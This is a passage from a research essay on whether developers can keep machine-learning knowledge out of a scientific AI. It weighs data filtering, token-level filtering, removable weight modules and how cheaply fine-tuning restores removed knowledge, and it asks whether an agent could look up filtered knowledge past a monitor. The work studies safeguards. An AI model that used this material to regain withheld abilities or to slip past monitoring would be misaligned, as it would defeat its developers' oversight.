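The claim that a model can look up missing knowledge does not depend on what is in its weights. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", and it needs the last two for zebras. If a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Unlearning can at best match never having trained on tigers, and a model never trained on them has the same weakness. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs, but they doubt that such filters can be complete. Wei's point about tools and O'Brien's second thoughts also support this claim. For it to apply to machine learning, the useful knowledge must be written down where the model can reach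 it, and reading it must be enough for the model to use it. Published papers and public code meet the first condition, but unpublished results mostly don't. Reading may not be enough for skills such as diagnosing a failing training run, which people learn largely by practice.

One participant in the debate over Wei's statement went further, arguing that even with a perfect filter, an agent with a search tool could still look up machine learning. The developer would then need a model that declines to use what it finds or a monitor that catches it, and a developer who had those would no longer need the filter. That follows only if the monitor is reliable by itself. If it misses some attempts, the filter still helps, because a model that has to look up machine learning before using it gives the monitor more chances to catch it than a model that already knows the subject.

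## How much machine learning frontier physical science needs

Physicists and chemists use machine learning, so a scientific AI would be less useful to them if it knew nothing about it. The AI needs the mathematics that machine learning shares with physical science, but it can do without recent unpublished machine-learning results. Named concepts and engineering practices are harder to classify because the AI needs some of them and not others.

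Some terms in the table need explaining. Monte Carlo sampling estimates an average by drawing random cases. Automatic differentiation software computes a program's derivatives from its code. GPUs are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A spin glass is a disordered magnet whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions, so it can settle into very many different arrangements. A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its developers add data, weights or computing power.

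| Item | Layer | Use in physics and chemistry | Use in building AI | Loss to science without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares and gradient descent | Shared mathematics | Fitting measurements; finding a molecule's lowest-energy shape | Training nearly every neural network | Prohibitive |
| Monte Carlo sampling | Shared mathematics | Averaging over the states of a warm material | Generating samples; estimating sums too long to compute | Prohibitive |
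| Automatic differentiation | Shared mathematics, packaged as software | Getting forces from energies | Getting gradients for training | Large |
| Parallel linear algebra on GPUs | Engineering practice | Running simulations and quantum calculations | Training and running large models | Large, except at the very largest scale |
| Spin-glass theory | Shared mathematics | Explaining disordered materials | Theory of neural networks; little daily use | Moderate, with almost no effect on AI research |
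| The transformer | Named concept | Some recent models of atoms | Nearly all large language models | Small but growing |
| Reinforcement learning | Named concept | Controlling some experiments | Training models to reason and use tools | Small |
| Scaling laws | Named concept | Judging how much data a model of atoms needs | Planning large training runs | Small but growing |

A developer who wanted to filter out machine learning would first have to decide what counts as machine learning. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched for 255 machine-learning techniques in the titles and abstracts of papers from 1990 to 2025 and found 4.9 million papers. They define machine learning as automatic pattern recognition, so their list includes linear regression. A filter built on that definition would remove papers that only fit a straight line to measurements.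 Some of their keywords also have other meanings in certain fields, so they dropped "neural network" from their analysis of neuroscience, where it can mean a network in a brain, and "GPT" from pharmacology, where it is a marker of liver damage.

The named concepts look easier to drop, and a few years ago they probably were. But Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026), in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, describe plain transformers that learn directly from the positions of atoms, without any built-in rules about symmetry, and that follow scaling laws of the kind familiar from language models. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, write the law for the amount of data $N$ as

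$$\mathcal{L}(N) \propto N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error. If $\alpha$ were 0.25, sixteen times as much data would halve the error. A language-model developer planning a training run would recognise the formula at once. The same review also describes a transformer, trained on molecules, whose internal workings partly match Coulomb's law of electric force, although nobody had built the law into it. A scientific AI that had never heard of transformers would struggle to make sense of that result, and it is a result about physics.

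### Methods that came out of physics

The overlap is partly a matter of history. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that underlies machine learning with neural networks. Hopfield's network stores images by borrowing the energy formula for a set of atomic magnets:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

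In a magnet, $s_i$ is the direction atom $i$ points and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the pull between two atoms. In the network, $s_i$ is a pixel and $w_{ij}$ is the connection between two pixels. Training chooses connections that give the saved images low energy. Given a damaged image, the network changes pixels one by one to lower the energy until it reaches the saved image most like the damaged one. Hinton's Boltzmann machine builds on this network with tools from statistical physics. Its training makes the examples it has seen likely to arise when the machine runs, and it can then produce new examples of the same type.

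Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, came from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, started with a picture and added a little random noise at each of many steps until only noise remained. They then trained a model to run the process backwards. In the version with ordinary Gaussian noise, the two directions are

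$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right), \qquad p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(f_\mu(x_t,t),\ f_\Sigma(x_t,t)\right),$$

where $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds. A result from 1949 says that if the steps are small enough, the backward process has the same mathematical form as the forward one. The model therefore has to learn only two functions, the average $f_\mu$ and the spread $f_\Sigma$ of each backward step. To work out how probable the model thinks a given picture is, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took a cue from the Jarzynski equality, which relates the work spent in pushing a system from one state to another to the difference in free energy between the two. Machine-learning researchers already had a version of it under another name, annealed importance sampling.

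Physicists still publish on machine learning. In *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Salazar (2017) trained a restricted Boltzmann machine and checked that it obeys a theorem about heat exchange. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) cites papers on diffusion models in *Nature Communications* and *Physical Review X*. *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024) cites a review of the statistical mechanics of deep learning in a journal of condensed matter physics. A filter that sorted papers by journal would keep all of these.

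This overlap is less damaging to the proposal than it may appear. An AI that designs superconductors needs statistical mechanics, but it doesn't need the papers that apply statistical mechanics to neural networks. Without them, it would lose the small branch of physics that studies learning. Knowing the physics also isn't enough to know the machine-learning methods that draw on it. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took their framework from thermodynamics, but they learned the functions $f_\mu$ and $f_\Sigma$ with neural networks, which came from machine learning.

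Chemistry and machine learning have also influenced each other. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts Meta-DENDRAL among the first important machine-learning systems. It came out of a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s and learned rules for reading mass spectra, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure.

### Machine learning as a scientific instrument

The larger loss would come from tools that scientists use now. To simulate a material, a physicist needs the force on every atom. The usual way to get it is density functional theory, which finds approximate solutions to the quantum equations for the electrons, and it is too expensive for anything but small systems and short times. A learned interatomic potential is a function, often a neural network, that researchers fit to the results of such calculations. It takes the positions of the atoms and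 predicts their energy $E_\theta$, and the force on atom $i$ follows by differentiation:

$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E_\theta}{\partial x_i}.$$

Behler and colleagues report that a potential for a single material can be about as accurate as quantum calculations after training on a few thousand structures. General-purpose potentials aim to cover much of the periodic table, and materials datasets now contain hundreds of millions of structures. Researchers routinely use these tools to simulate glasses and the boundaries between crystal grains, and to scan thousands to millions of candidate materials for stability. Creed and colleagues mention a study of niobium diselenide one or two layers thick, in which ripples in the electron density help determine whether the material superconducts or insulates. Standard quantum methods would have required too much computation for that study.

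Biologists use AlphaFold 2 to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. King notes that its public database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. In large simulations, surrogate models learn to imitate a slow calculation and then replace it. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the weather model FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches.

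Estimates of how common all this is differ widely, mostly because people count different things:

- Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. The physical sciences account for 33,050 of them. AI's share of scientific output is between 5.8 and 8.8 percent, depending on the field.
- Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for papers that used AI. Physics World reports that they covered 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in physics and five other sciences, and AAP's *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies* gives the number with signs of AI use as 310,957. That is about 0.75 percent, but most of those years came before the current tools.
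- Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, counted only papers that used a large pretrained model. In 2024, 1.1 percent of all papers used one as it was and 0.3 percent adapted one. This leaves out any network that a research group trained from scratch.

Mentions of AI have grown even faster. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that the number of papers containing the term in the *Nature* family of journals rose more than seventy-fold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. But mentioning AI is weak evidence of using it. Trišović and colleagues found that counting citations of pretrained models overstated their actual use by 160 percent over the past five years.

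The average paper is a poor guide to how much frontier science needs machine learning. Even by Stanford HAI's figures, more than nine papers in ten have nothing to do with AI, so a defender of the proposal can fairly say that most science is still done without it. But Behler and colleagues call machine learning an essential tool in many domains of science, and they single out atomic-scale simulation of matter, which would make up much of a search for new superconductors.

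### Using the tools without understanding them

A scientific AI might use learned potentials the way many chemists use spectrometers, without being able to build them. It would call finished programs that someone else had trained. Existing software already allows this. Through the informal standard interface, a program passes in the types and positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell, and gets back energies, forces and stresses. The call is the same whether a neural network or a quantum calculation produces them. For AlphaFold's structures, the AI could often look them up in the database without running the model.

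Behler and colleagues give the reply some further support. They write that fine-tuning a general-purpose potential is often unnecessary, because the potential already differs less from the quantum calculation than that calculation differs from experiment.

The reply is weaker when a tool needs retraining. According to the same roadmap, researchers frequently fine-tune general-purpose potentials to reach the accuracy a particular system requires. Across all of science, Trišović and colleagues estimate that in 2023 about 60,500 papers used a pretrained model as it was and 20,700 adapted one, about a quarter of the total. Among the fields they could measure reliably, physics had the fastest growth in adapting models. Some simulations retrain the potential while they run. When the atoms reach an arrangement unlike any in the training data, the program pauses, runs a quantum calculation for that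 arrangement and updates the potential. Creed and colleagues warn that this disturbs the statistics of the simulation, so the researcher must restart it to get accurate properties.

A person or a fixed program could do some of this retraining for the AI. Behler and colleagues describe software that packages the common steps into reusable blocks. But they say building a complete loop, which automatically determines when to collect new data and retrain, still requires expertise in every subject involved.

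Errors are the other difficulty, because a learned potential can be badly wrong without any sign of it. Most training data come from atoms near their resting positions. Potentials trained on such data tend to underestimate the energy of strained arrangements, such as an atom squeezing between its neighbours on the way to a new site. Creed and colleagues cite benchmarks in which a potential was off by only 0.008 electronvolts on the energy of a system but by 0.74 electronvolts on the barrier an atom has to cross. The rate at which atoms cross a barrier of height $E_b$ goes roughly as

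$$e^{-E_b / k_B T},$$

and at room temperature $k_B T$ is about 0.026 electronvolts. An error of 0.74 in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of more than a trillion. Someone designing a battery from that potential would learn nothing useful about how fast its ions move, though the usual accuracy score would look excellent.

Catching the error requires only physics, by running the quantum calculation at a few points along the atom's path and comparing the results with the potential's predictions. Guessing the cause requires knowing only that a fitted curve is least reliable away from the data, which is part of the shared mathematics. Repairing the potential requires machine-learning knowledge, because someone has to choose new training structures and check that the retrained potential still does well what it did well before. A scientific AI without that knowledge could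 therefore probably tell that a tool was failing but would have to ask for help to fix it.

That dependence has a drawback, though nobody has measured how large it is. In the theoretical model in *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), improvements in AI raise scientific productivity more when a larger share of scientists are AI experts. This suggests that a laboratory would gain less from each new generation of AI tools if its best researcher were an AI that could never become an expert in them. There is also little experience to go on. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), papers on AI scientists, which are systems meant to carry out research themselves, made up only about 0.06 percent of publishing in chemistry and materials science in 2025. In nearly all other work with AI tools, people have supplied whatever understanding the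 tools required.

The age and size of the models that scientists use favor the proposal more. Trišović and colleagues found that the models used in physics papers were 6.0 years old on average, and those in materials science papers 5.8 years. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists in all fields adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights. Learned potentials are typically many orders of magnitude smaller than even a moderate language model, as Creed and colleagues point out. None of these models requires the engineering practice of a leading AI laboratory, so a developer could withhold knowledge of that practice and still leave in the knowledge needed to fit and repair a small network.

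However, scientists may be using old, small models because they can't afford better ones. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using larger models appeared in more prominent journals and gathered more citations, even after controlling for year and field. They call this evidence suggestive, and well-funded groups might have both larger models and better-known papers. If larger models do lead to better science, physics will come to need more of the machine-learning engineering that the proposal would withhold.

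### Programming

Much AI research is software engineering and running experiments, and a scientific AI has to be good at both. King describes agentic scientific systems that plan and carry out research on a computer, which may include generating ideas, searching the literature, writing and running code, analysing the results and writing reports. Machine-learning research involves the same tasks. In 2025 a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted a paper by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, a system of this general type. METR's estimate of how much AI help with code has sped up progress at Anthropic also suggests that coding ability is useful for AI research.

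A developer can't avoid this by making the scientific AI a poor programmer, because bad code is an obstacle to science that the developer would want to remove. Stanford HAI reports a test in which AI agents answered questions about observations of the Earth and their code failed 58 percent of the time, though newer models probably do better.

Physicists and AI developers also share much of their software. Behler and colleagues describe it as a stack that starts with the chips and the libraries for linear algebra and for communication between chips. The next layer contains PyTorch and JAX, general frameworks with automatic differentiation, designed for deep learning in industry. Only the layers above those are specific to physics, such as the code that lists each atom's neighbours or adds up electric forces over long distances. A scientific AI that can find a bug in the shared layers can also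 find it for an AI company. Behler and colleagues expect AI coding agents to take over much of the work of connecting the layers and keeping up with changes in them, so laboratories will want a scientific AI that can work on this software.

Traditional simulation programs are in C++ or Fortran, while machine-learning researchers work mostly in Python with PyTorch or JAX, so a developer could keep the first group of tools and filter out the second. Anthropic has removed knowledge of a niche programming language from an experimental model without hurting its general performance, measured by how well it predicts text. But current science uses both groups together. A learned potential has to run inside the traditional programs, and some quantum chemistry codes now use the machine-learning frameworks too. Behler and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of software "increasingly artificial".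 An AI that programs well in Fortran would also need little more than a manual to start using PyTorch.

Removing code more broadly might damage the model's reasoning as well as its programming. If Millidge is right that training on code improves reasoning in general, a scientific AI needs code even for problems that involve no programming. It is not known whether machine-learning papers help in the same way. Anthropic's experiment also removed nuclear physics without harming general performance, so removing one technical subject doesn't necessarily damage the rest. But the experiment tested how well the model predicts text, which is easier than solving a research problem.

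The scientific AI would lack experience with very large training runs, as computational physicists do. Behler and colleagues acknowledge that their field largely did not drive the revolution in software and hardware on which it relies, and physicists can use PyTorch every day without learning why a language model's training fails after several weeks. A scientific AI with a computational physicist's skills could still write an AI company's test programs, speed up its code and run its smaller experiments.

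## Filtering the training data and building removable modules

To keep a model from learning a subject, a developer has to find text about it among trillions of tokens, using a method that takes little enough compute to run on all of them. Several AI companies filter their pretraining text for dangerous material, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had given precise details of what it removed or how well this worked. The biology filter they built for *Deep Ignorance* is public, and a developer could build a machine-learning filter in much the same way.

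### How a filter works

The process starts with a keyword screen. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology, then searched every document in their training text for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training set. This step took very little compute because looking up words doesn't require a neural network.

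A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, then scores how likely each document flagged by the screen is to belong to the unwanted subject. This step is meant to keep harmless text, such as a hospital's hand-washing advice that mentions pathogens twice, from being removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 examples, including harmless general biology. Because the classifier read only flagged documents, it used an estimated 0.83 percent of the computing power used to train the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

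The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more of everything else. Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on text about weapons and found that setting the threshold too low mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

A filtered model might do worse simply because it was trained on less text. Chen and colleagues avoided this by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the training data about the same.

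It is hard to tell in advance whether a classifier will work. Chen and colleagues compared six methods. One method trained a "canary" model on harmful text and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. They scored most of the methods by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as a classifier catches more unwanted documents and flags fewer harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to look for, scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they also tried using it to check what the small model had flagged. A model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

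Chen and colleagues suspect the test was at fault, because language models had written all its documents, which differ from real web pages. A developer filtering out machine learning would therefore have to train models on the filtered text and test those, which costs far more than testing a classifier.

### The arithmetic of a rare subject

Even a very good filter makes a lot of mistakes. Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, 1 percent of them about machine learning, and a filter catches 99 percent of the machine-learning text but wrongly removes 1 percent of everything else. It would miss 1 billion tokens of machine-learning text and remove 99 billion tokens of other text.

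| Billions of tokens | Machine learning | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 100 | 9,900 |
| Removed | 99 | 99 |
| Kept | 1 | 9,801 |

Half of the text that this filter removes is innocent. In general, if the subject makes up a fraction $p$ of the corpus, and the filter catches a fraction $r$ of it and wrongly removes a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share of removed text that really belongs to the subject is

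$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

This share is called precision, and $r$ is called recall. Precision falls quickly as the subject gets rarer. If machine learning were only 0.1 percent of the corpus, the same filter would have a precision of about 9 percent. The invented numbers are not far from real ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier at 44 percent and its recall at 98 percent.

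The 99 billion innocent tokens lost are only 1 percent of the innocent text, but they could include a good part of the text on computational physics. A classifier's mistakes usually cluster around the edge of the subject, which for machine learning includes statistics, numerical code and physics papers that use neural networks.

The developer could have a second classifier check everything the filter flagged. Suppose it restores 80 percent of the innocent text and, by mistake, 2 percent of the machine-learning text. The amount of innocent text lost then falls from 99 billion tokens to about 20 billion, but the amount of machine-learning text that gets through rises from 1 billion tokens to about 3 billion.

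It is harder to say whether a leak of 1 billion tokens matters. The leak is only about one token in ten thousand of the remaining data, but it is 25 times as large as the roughly 40 million tokens that Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used for each of several specialist subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Training on that amount made a clear difference to how well their models predicted text on those subjects. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even a small absolute amount of malicious text can influence a large model, which suggests that the developer should worry about the amount that leaks as well as its share.

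### What filtered models fail to learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter used keywords alone and removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, which was deliberately too much, to avoid missing dangerous text. Their weaker filter differed only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where a classifier kept about half of the documents that the keywords would have removed.

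The researchers tested the models on questions about potentially dangerous biology, each with four possible answers. Guessing would score 25 percent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. To make the test fairer, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together and instead measured the probability it assigned to each answer. In that version, the filtered models scored close to chance. The filter had less effect on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the models could still use shortcuts to pick an answer. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no clear loss.

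Chen and colleagues report a much smaller effect. Their unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of weapons questions correctly, and the filtered one 30.8 percent. Guessing would again have scored 25 percent, so the reduction they report is

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

The filter removed a third of the model's knowledge of the target subject, but the model knew rather little about it to begin with. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which none of their tests of harmless capabilities showed a significant drop, whereas O'Brien and colleagues erred on the side of removing too much. This may explain part of the difference between their results. Neither experiment shows what a filter would do to a model that knows the target subject as well as current models know machine learning.

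O'Brien and colleagues also tested something close to Millidge's fallback of training a model on subtly wrong text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous-biology documents in two versions, one with errors a non-expert wouldn't notice and one that was wildly wrong, and mixed the results into the training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The filtered models often scored higher on dangerous biology after training on the false documents, possibly because text that sounded like biology helped them guess. Wrong machine-learning text could likewise raise a model's scores on machine-learning questions.

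### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole superconductor paper, even if only two paragraphs of it describe training a neural network. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

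They tried two methods. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. If $F$ is the set of flagged positions in the text, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin F} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Removal also replaces each flagged word with a blank marker. Loss masking keeps the sentences intelligible, but the model may still learn something about the flagged words by reading them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

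Both methods need a label for every word. Rathi and Radford made these labels using features that researchers had already extracted from the internal activity of another language model. They labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two features connected with medicine, and also labelled neighbouring words that activated such features more weakly. They then trained a small classifier to predict these labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term, depending on what comes before and after it.

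Filtering tokens preserved more of the models' knowledge of biology than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their written answers to health questions were mostly nonsense, including one that began by saying bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

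The method looks well suited to machine learning, which appears in short passages throughout scientific writing and code. A developer could hide the paragraphs on neural networks in a superconductor paper and keep those on crystals. Such short passages are worth removing because a model can learn from surprisingly little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in them.

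Token filtering is sensitive to labeling errors, however. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold and training larger models, but the more aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything else.

They also tested whether a model could learn to decline questions about a subject filtered from its training data. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, and still answered ordinary questions. Models trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A scientific AI could probably learn to say that it doesn't know machine learning and that someone else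 should retrain the broken tool. Training it to discuss small neural networks but decline questions about large ones might be harder, because the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

### What happens in larger models

Experiments so far suggest that filtering keeps working as models grow, even though larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size as both got larger, and Roland and colleagues saw the same trend up to 5 billion weights. However, Roland and colleagues also found that larger filtered models were still better at the missing subject than smaller ones, so the gap widened because the unfiltered models improved even more.

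The clearest evidence on this comes from protein language models, which treat a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in letters that the developer has hidden. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. A public database lists which proteins come from viruses, so the labels were probably much more accurate than any a developer could get for web pages. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements.

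| Improvement in rank correlation from the smallest to the largest model | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filter had essentially no effect on how much the models improved on other proteins. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved about 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones (95 percent interval, 13 to 60 percent), even though this filter had removed every protein listed as viral. Some of that improvement may have come from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in. The rest presumably came from general knowledge of how proteins work. A scientific AI trained without machine-learning text might similarly get better at machine learning as it grows, because it would also get better at mathematics and programming.

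The average also hid considerable variation among virus families. When Maiwald and colleagues tested the largest model on filling in hidden letters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77 percent of the lost performance on viruses. Filtering seemed to reduce performance most where the unfiltered model had been strongest. In the mutation test, influenza's family showed almost no loss. A developer who removed machine-learning knowledge would need to test engineering practice separately from named concepts, because a low average score could hide knowledge that remained in one of these areas.

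Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. No controlled experiment has tested this on models as large as the leading ones.

The closest thing to a test is Moonshot AI's attempt to limit hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which makes it about 600 times as large as the largest model in Roland and colleagues' experiments. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that cyber-related text and tasks had gotten into two late stages of training, and removed them from both. The stages were mid-training, which follows the bulk of pretraining and uses more carefully chosen text, and reinforcement learning.

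The drop in the hacking score that Moonshot reported means that the filtered model failed 19.0 percent of the tasks, twice the 9.5 percent that the unfiltered version failed. The unfiltered version scored close to the maximum, where a test can hide differences in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, so it is unclear how much the filter achieved in absolute terms. In a British and American evaluation published by NIST, the American standards agency, the earlier Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

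Moonshot's experience is weak evidence about pretraining filters because the reported changes mostly concern later stages of training. But it does show that large models now acquire many of their practical skills in reinforcement learning, which the academic experiments leave out. A developer who filtered every machine-learning paper out of the pretraining text could therefore still teach the subject by having the model practise on tasks that involve training neural networks.

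### Putting the subject in removable weights

Filtering forces the developer to label nearly everything correctly and to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. A removable module relaxes both requirements. Shilov and colleagues reserve some of the weights in every layer of a transformer for the unwanted subject, and call their method Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM. Training depends on the label of each piece of text:

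- Text labelled as the unwanted subject passes through the whole network, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
- Text labelled as general passes through a network in which the reserved weights are temporarily zero. The other weights therefore learn to manage without them.
- Text without a reliable label trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

For the unwanted subject, with $\theta_f$ for the reserved weights and $\theta_r$ for the rest, an ordinary gradient step becomes

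$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta \nabla_{\theta_f} L, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r.$$

When training ends, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero.

Once the reserved weights have become good at predicting text on the unwanted subject, an unlabelled document on that subject mostly changes those weights, because they already contribute much of the prediction. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and leaving some of it unlabelled. Filtering soon became much less effective, since a filtered model learns from every Spanish story that gets through. The module absorbed much of the unlabelled Spanish, and deleting the module removed more of the language than filtering did, though the model's English was somewhat worse. The share that leaked into the other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million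 to 64 million weights, all tiny by current standards.

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. For any given level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than a filter that dropped only biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed about 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability.

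Roland and colleagues built on this idea in Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, which adds a separate block of neurons for each subject. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts the text with both its general weights and its virology module. Training updates the virology module every time and the general weights less often or not at all. On general text, training sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the model works well whichever modules remain later.

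The researchers tested GRAM on models with 800 million weights, using 16 billion tokens of general text and small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject nearly as well as leaving the subject's text out of training. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 possible models, which would take 16 separate runs to produce by filtering. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

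A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data and then taught it each subject through LoRA, a small set of add-on weights that the developer can attach or remove. GRAM did better when the model had to use several subjects at once and when half the training data had no labels. In the test with missing labels, GRAM also removed more knowledge than filtering did.

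This last result may be the most useful one for machine learning. A developer could label the obvious material, such as papers about language models, and hope that the module also absorbs related unlabelled passages in code and physics papers. However, Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would miss some kinds of text much more than others, perhaps forum posts and comments in code. They list this as an open question. The developer would also have to decide which part of the model should learn from text about the small neural networks that physicists use. If the module learns from it, deleting the module may remove the knowledge needed to repair an interatomic potential, but if the general weights do, they will learn a fair amount of machine learning.

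A scientific AI would need to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to do so. They measured how well their models predict text, so nobody knows whether deleting the nuclear physics module stops a model from solving nuclear physics problems.

### The cost of teaching the subject back

Filtering is of little use if a few minutes of fine-tuning can restore the missing subject, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo their filter by training the models on the dangerous-biology documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the biology knowledge either. This result is encouraging for a scientific AI because laboratories will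 want to fine-tune it on their own data, although a physics laboratory's data may include machine-learning code.

This resistance costs little to overcome. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost less than $100. Restoring the missing performance in their largest protein model took between $47 and $79 of computing, and smaller models cost less.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to raise the price by making the model actively worse at the unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, measured in tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they then took one step in the opposite direction on some of the most strongly medical documents:

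$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_F(\theta),$$

where $L_F$ is the loss on those documents and $c$ sets the strength of the push. They used a more elaborate rule for updating the weights, but the principle is the same. At about 1 billion weights, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, against 0.10 million after filtering alone. In their smallest model the method only tripled the requirement, so the benefit seems to grow with size. General ability barely suffered, though knowledge of biology suffered somewhat more than it did from filtering alone.

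The studies set different goals for recovery, so their figures can't rank the methods against one another.

| Study | Missing subject | Method | What it took to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous biology | Filtering | Up to 10,000 steps or about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Filtering | 85 to 92 million tokens |
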